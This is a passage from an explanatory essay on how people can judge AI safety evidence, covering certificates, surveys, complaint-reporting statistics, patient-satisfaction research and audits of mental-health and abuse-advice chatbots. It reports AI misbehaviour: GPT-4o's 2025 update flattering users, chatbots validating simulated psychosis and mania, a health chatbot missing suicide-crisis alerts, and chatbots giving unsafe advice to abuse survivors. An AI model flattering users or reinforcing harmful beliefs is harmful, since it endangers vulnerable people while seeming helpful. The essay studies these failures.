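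Reports on AI have the same problem. Ruth couldn't follow a long safety case, and she could learn nothing about lethal answers from a single score of 97 percent. She could understand a statement such as "In tests of 10,000 questions about common medicines, two answers could have caused serious injury", but she would also need some reason to believe the testers.

O'Neill seems to go too far in calling the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction". She herself judges a system of accountability partly by whether it helps people place trust well, and finding that out requires experiments on people. The robo-advisor study suggests that even excellent evidence can fail to help if its readers don't know how to interpret it.

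### Who certifies the certifier?

Ruth can leave the testing to experts and go by their certificate or audit, but she then has to decide whether to trust them. In the robo-advisor study, the researchers invented FinBot's certificate. It named a real TÜV department that wasn't yet certifying AI systems, and a participant couldn't have told from the certificate that it was invented.

A second organisation could check the certifier, but then someone would have to check that organisation too. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, accepts that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. If people had guarantees, they wouldn't need trust, and every system of guarantees eventually rests on somebody people have to trust. This applies even to mathematical proof, since FinBot's customers had only the bank's word that the proof existed.

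Certificates can still make Ruth's problem easier. A certifier examines many products, so it builds up a record that outsiders can inspect. They can ask who pays it, whether it publishes its methods and how often it refuses a certificate. If a certifier has never refused a certificate, its approval is almost no evidence that a product is safe, because it may be approving unsafe products too. Ruth might not look into this herself, but journalists, regulators and competitors can.

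Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians in which only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Nine in ten said that mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust. Noetel uses the survey to argue for regulating AI.

This seems to conflict with the robo-advisor study, in which a certificate and a proof left trust unchanged. But the survey asked people to predict their own reactions, which they may do badly. They were also imagining laws that would bind every developer, a much bigger change than a seal on one product. What people say about trust can also differ from what they do. O'Neill notes that people who tell pollsters they distrust scientists and engineers still rely on high-tech medical devices, although she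 adds that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, likewise found that half of Australians used AI regularly even though trust in it was low.

If O'Neill is right, higher trust would be a poor measure of whether the safeguards worked. Suppose incident reports required by law showed that Ruth's chatbot had given dozens of people dangerous advice about their tablets. Her trust in it ought to fall, even though the law had worked.

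## When should users' feelings and complaints carry weight?

Many incident reports begin with a user who thinks something is wrong. Users are well placed to notice some problems because they far outnumber testers and ask questions that no tester thought of. They also notice when a chatbot flatters, pressures or upsets them, which a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong will miss. Most people feel safe with good and bad systems alike, so their complaints tend to be more informative than their contentment.

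Users also know things about their own lives that experts don't. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' advice to people whose partners spy on them or harass them through phones, accounts and other technology. Experts judged whether the advice was accurate, complete and safe, while survivors of such abuse judged whether they could act on it. When one chatbot suggested getting a separate phone plan, a participant replied that this would be difficult because their spouse paid the bills, and that it could start an argument about why they wanted one.

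### How a complaint becomes evidence

A single complaint rarely shows what caused the harm. Suppose Ruth's husband has a bad nosebleed the day after she follows the chatbot's advice about his blood thinner. The advice may have caused the nosebleed, or he might have had it anyway.

Medicine has the same problem with new drugs, because clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. Around 1960, thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects after their mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy, and doctors who saw several such cases raised the alarm. Many countries then set up systems for reporting suspected side effects. A report to one of these systems doesn't prove that a drug did harm. It raises a hypothesis, which analysts can check by comparing reports about different drugs:

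proportional reporting ratio = share of reports about this drug that mention the problem ÷ share of reports about other drugs that mention it

A chatbot company could do the same with its models. Suppose it has 2,000 complaints about its new model, and 60 of them (3 percent) concern advice about blood thinners. Of 50,000 complaints about its other models, 500 (1 percent) do. The ratio is 3, which is a good reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that the new model gives bad advice three times as often, since a clinic may have recommended the new model to all its patients who take blood thinners.

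The next step is to look for the cause. With a drug, investigators check whether the symptoms began after the patient started taking it and ended after the patient stopped. They may then compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. Chatbots are easier to test repeatedly. If Ruth saved her conversation, the company can put her question to the same model a thousand times, change one detail at a time, and try the question on the previous model.

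Reporting systems miss many harms. Most people who suffer a side effect never report it, so a small number of reports doesn't show that a drug is safe. People can't report a harm they never discover, and some who discover one don't connect it with the drug or chatbot that caused it.

Publicity also distorts complaint data. If a news story raises the share of affected users who complain from 1 to 5 percent, complaints increase fivefold even though the chatbot is no more dangerous. Publicity about one problem can hide another. Suppose it leads another 4,000 people to complain that the new model is rude. The 60 complaints about blood thinners are then only 1 percent of the 6,000 total, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1. The warning sign disappears even though the company still has all 60 complaints.

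Reports also don't show how many people used the product without trouble. Sixty complaints could come from 1,000 conversations about blood thinners or from a million. Drug regulators can estimate use from prescriptions and sales. A chatbot company can count its conversations and sort them by topic, but outsiders usually can't, so they have to ask the company for the total to calculate a complaint rate.

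### Where complaints about AI go

Some public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions and group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news stories for incidents. Developers can use these collections to test their own products for problems found elsewhere. But both rely heavily on the press, which is unlikely to cover a mistake about one person's tablets. A rise in the number of entries may mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that journalists are more interested in it.

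Companies also receive complaints directly, through feedback buttons, forms and support staff. Complaints helped expose flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users complained the model had become obsequious, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Users' approval in an earlier trial had helped persuade OpenAI to release that same update, so their complaints revealed a problem that their ratings had missed. One likely reason is that other people can check a complaint. If someone complains that a chatbot praises terrible ideas, anyone can type in a terrible idea and see. A thumbs-up doesn't identify what the user liked, so nobody can check whether they were right to like it. The complaints still couldn't show how often the model flattered people or which part of the update caused it.

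### When the feeling is part of the outcome

A feeling sometimes matters whether or not it is evidence of anything else. If a hospital's chatbot humiliates patients, it has failed them, even if all its medical advice is correct. *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (Anhang Price and Elliott, 2014) calls patients' experience "an essential element in any assessment of health care quality". According to a UCLA presentation on patient surveys, patients are the best source of information about communication, courtesy, respect and access to care. A patient who says a doctor didn't listen could be mistaken, but nobody is better placed to say whether the patient felt heard.

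Fear is a harm in the same way. Suppose Ruth's husband moves into a care home where a robot lifts him out of bed. The robot has never dropped anyone, but it frightens him every morning. Engineers could measure the force of its grip and correctly conclude that it is safe, but he would still start every day badly. His fear might also cause an injury if he grabs at the robot's arm or tries to get up alone to avoid it. Many people's fear of self-driving cars is also a harm, even where the cars are safer than human drivers.

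Robot researchers measure this fear with questionnaires. One of the most widely used, the Godspeed questionnaire, has a section on perceived safety in which people rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent (still) to surprised. The answers describe how a person feels near the robot, not whether it could crush a hand. The third scale is also an odd measure of fear, since a robot can surprise people pleasantly.

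Feeling comfortable can also make people safer. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* that respectful communication encourages patients to speak up, which gives staff a chance to prevent harm. For example, a patient who feels judged may not mention how much he drinks.

The care home should still measure comfort and safety separately, because a change can improve one and worsen the other. Quieter motors might calm Ruth's husband but make it harder for him to hear the robot coming. If nine in ten residents then said they felt safe with the robot, the home would know that most were comfortable with it in the mornings, but not how likely they were to be injured.

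### Do satisfied patients get safer care?

The best-known study comparing patients' satisfaction with their health outcomes is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). The researchers used a national survey in which American adults rated their care and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them. They then used death records to follow 36,428 of these adults for an average of 3.9 years. After adjustments for age, income, illness and other differences, the most satisfied quarter had a 26 percent higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (confidence interval 5 to 53 percent). The most satisfied quarter also spent about 9 percent more on prescription drugs and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

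One possible explanation is that some doctors keep patients happy by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, which can harm them. This would be the medical version of sycophancy. But the study didn't test that explanation, and critics proposed others. Very sick patients are more likely to die, and they may also rate their doctors more highly because they get more attention. Fenton and colleagues had considered this, and pointed out that the satisfied patients reported better health on average. The link between satisfaction and death also grew stronger when they left out people who had several chronic diseases and rated their health as poor.

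*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalysed the same survey and separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from deaths it couldn't. Satisfaction was linked to the deaths that care couldn't have prevented but had no significant link to the others. This is hard to explain if satisfied patients were dying of bad care. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was linked to mortality on its own, which fits the idea that sicker people get more attention. A year later, more than half the respondents had moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ratings, so one rating is a poor summary of several years of care.

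Some of the original team repeated the study with 92,952 people from the same survey, including years the first study covered (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for age, sex, income and similar factors. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of dying within the two years of the survey. The link was statistically significant only in women.

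Strangely, the link appears only after this adjustment. One possibility, which the study didn't test, is that cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own health generously. If so, a satisfied patient who reports "good" health may be sicker than a dissatisfied patient who reports the same, and the adjustment would create a link that has nothing to do with the doctors.

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, tested whether needless care leads to better patient ratings. They estimated how much care of little or no benefit the patients of 100,743 American doctors and other primary care professionals received, using eight common services, such as scans for ordinary headaches. The ratings came from a separate sample of the same professionals' patients, so one person's illness could hardly affect both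 figures. Ratings differed by at most 0.058 points on a ten-point scale between the groups that received the least needless care and those that received the most. The exception was waiting times, with which the patients who received the most needless care were less satisfied. The study covered only people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65, but it is good evidence against the idea that doctors can win approval with unnecessary tests.

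Hospitals that patients rate more highly have often had better outcomes. A Harvard study described in the Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* found that hospitals with higher ratings had lower death and readmission rates. Cardiovascular Business' *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates* describes a study of older surgical patients at 180 hospitals. Patients at higher-rated hospitals were less likely to die within 30 days and had fewer minor complications, but ratings were not linked to major complications or readmissions. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review of earlier research, also concluded that better patient experiences are associated with better safety in hospitals.

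King and colleagues' more recent review is less encouraging. Of its 30 studies, 7 consistently linked better experiences to better safety, 6 found no link and 17 had mixed results. None linked worse experiences to better safety. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and many studies measured safety by asking staff about their hospital's safety culture instead of counting injuries.

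Patients' ratings may therefore contain a little information about safety, probably because some of what patients notice also affects their risk. One study in King and colleagues' review linked patients' experiences to teamwork and adequate staffing. Patients notice when nobody answers the bell, and nurses on an understaffed ward may also make more mistakes with medicines. Users could notice similar signs in a chatbot, for instance if it keeps forgetting what they just told it. But a company can make an unreliable chatbot pleasant much more cheaply than a hospital can hire nurses, so good ratings probably deserve less weight for chatbots than for hospitals.

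### Mental-health and crisis chatbots

Many people turn to chatbots for emotional support because they are cheap, available at any hour and don't seem to judge. Comfort is a large part of what these people want, and many of them wouldn't otherwise see a therapist. Half the world's countries have 13 or fewer mental-health workers per 100,000 people, according to *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). But comfort can also be part of how a chatbot does harm, and Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how this might happen in people with different conditions.

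| Condition | What the chatbot does | How the user feels | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Reassures someone who fears contamination | Relieved for a while | The relief teaches them to seek reassurance again, and the checking continues |
| Mania | Welcomes exciting plans that leave no time for sleep | Validated | They do more and sleep less |
| Psychosis | Agrees that the neighbours are spying | Understood | They share more elaborate suspicions and become surer of them |

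If a chatbot works like this, the user's feeling of being understood helps cause the harm, even though a survey would record that feeling as a success.

To look for such patterns, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used an AI model to play users with one of five conditions and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky act. The model played each of the 30 combinations in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' replies on 13 kinds of risk. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

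Most of the chatbots behaved in concerning ways with some users. The problems were worst with simulated psychosis and mania and mildest with obsessive-compulsive disorder, so the first loop in the table may be less worrying in practice than the other two. Risk tended to build over several messages, and a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed much of it. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, reports that replacing one bad reply early in a conversation made later replies safer. A decrease in one kind of risk could also come with an increase in another, so a single safety score could hide a problem.

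The users in these conversations were simulated and had no real illness or feelings of comfort, so the study can't show how often people feel better while getting worse. They were also designed to draw out bad replies, and Oxford warns against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. In the preprint, the only clinician who checked the automated scores was a psychiatrist who was also an author. The published version added a study in which other clinicians' ratings agreed substantially with the automated ones. Newer models did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok, but even the newest in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

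People in a crisis can't see some of the failures that put them at risk. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes another *Nature Medicine* study, in which OpenAI's health chatbot did not consistently show a crisis alert when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Users who don't know that an alert should have appeared have no reason to complain that it didn't.

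Prakash and colleagues compared real people's opinions of chatbot advice about abuse with those of experts. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for survivors, Aimee and Ruth. Experts judged 86 percent of 268 answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In 21 cases, the chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, when it wouldn't help, such as when spyware was already on a phone. Someone who followed that advice might feel protected while their partner kept reading their messages.

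The researchers then asked 114 survivors how confident they would be in following the advice, which is close to what a company would want to know, though not quite the same as whether they felt safe. Aimee had the highest average confidence, 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the highest share of answers that experts called unsafe, at 74 percent. GPT-4o had the lowest share, at 54 percent. Aimee's lead in confidence over GPT-4o and Claude was small enough to be chance, and the experts marked only 43 of its answers. The comparison therefore shows that survivors didn't give Aimee lower ratings for its unsafe answers, but not that they preferred dangerous advice.

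Survivors were also no more confident in the answers that experts considered perfect than in the flawed ones. They rated only 22 perfect answers, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Survivors often disagreed with each other, perhaps because advice that suits one household is impossible in another. The models are now old, and each gave a single reply without asking about the person's situation.

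The survivors' comments were more informative than their scores. Seventy-two times, they raised the fear that following the advice would make an abuser more dangerous. The experts, working separately, recorded 80 cases in which a chatbot should have warned about this danger but didn't. A company could have learned from the comments which warning to add, but from the scores alone it would have concluded that Aimee was doing well.
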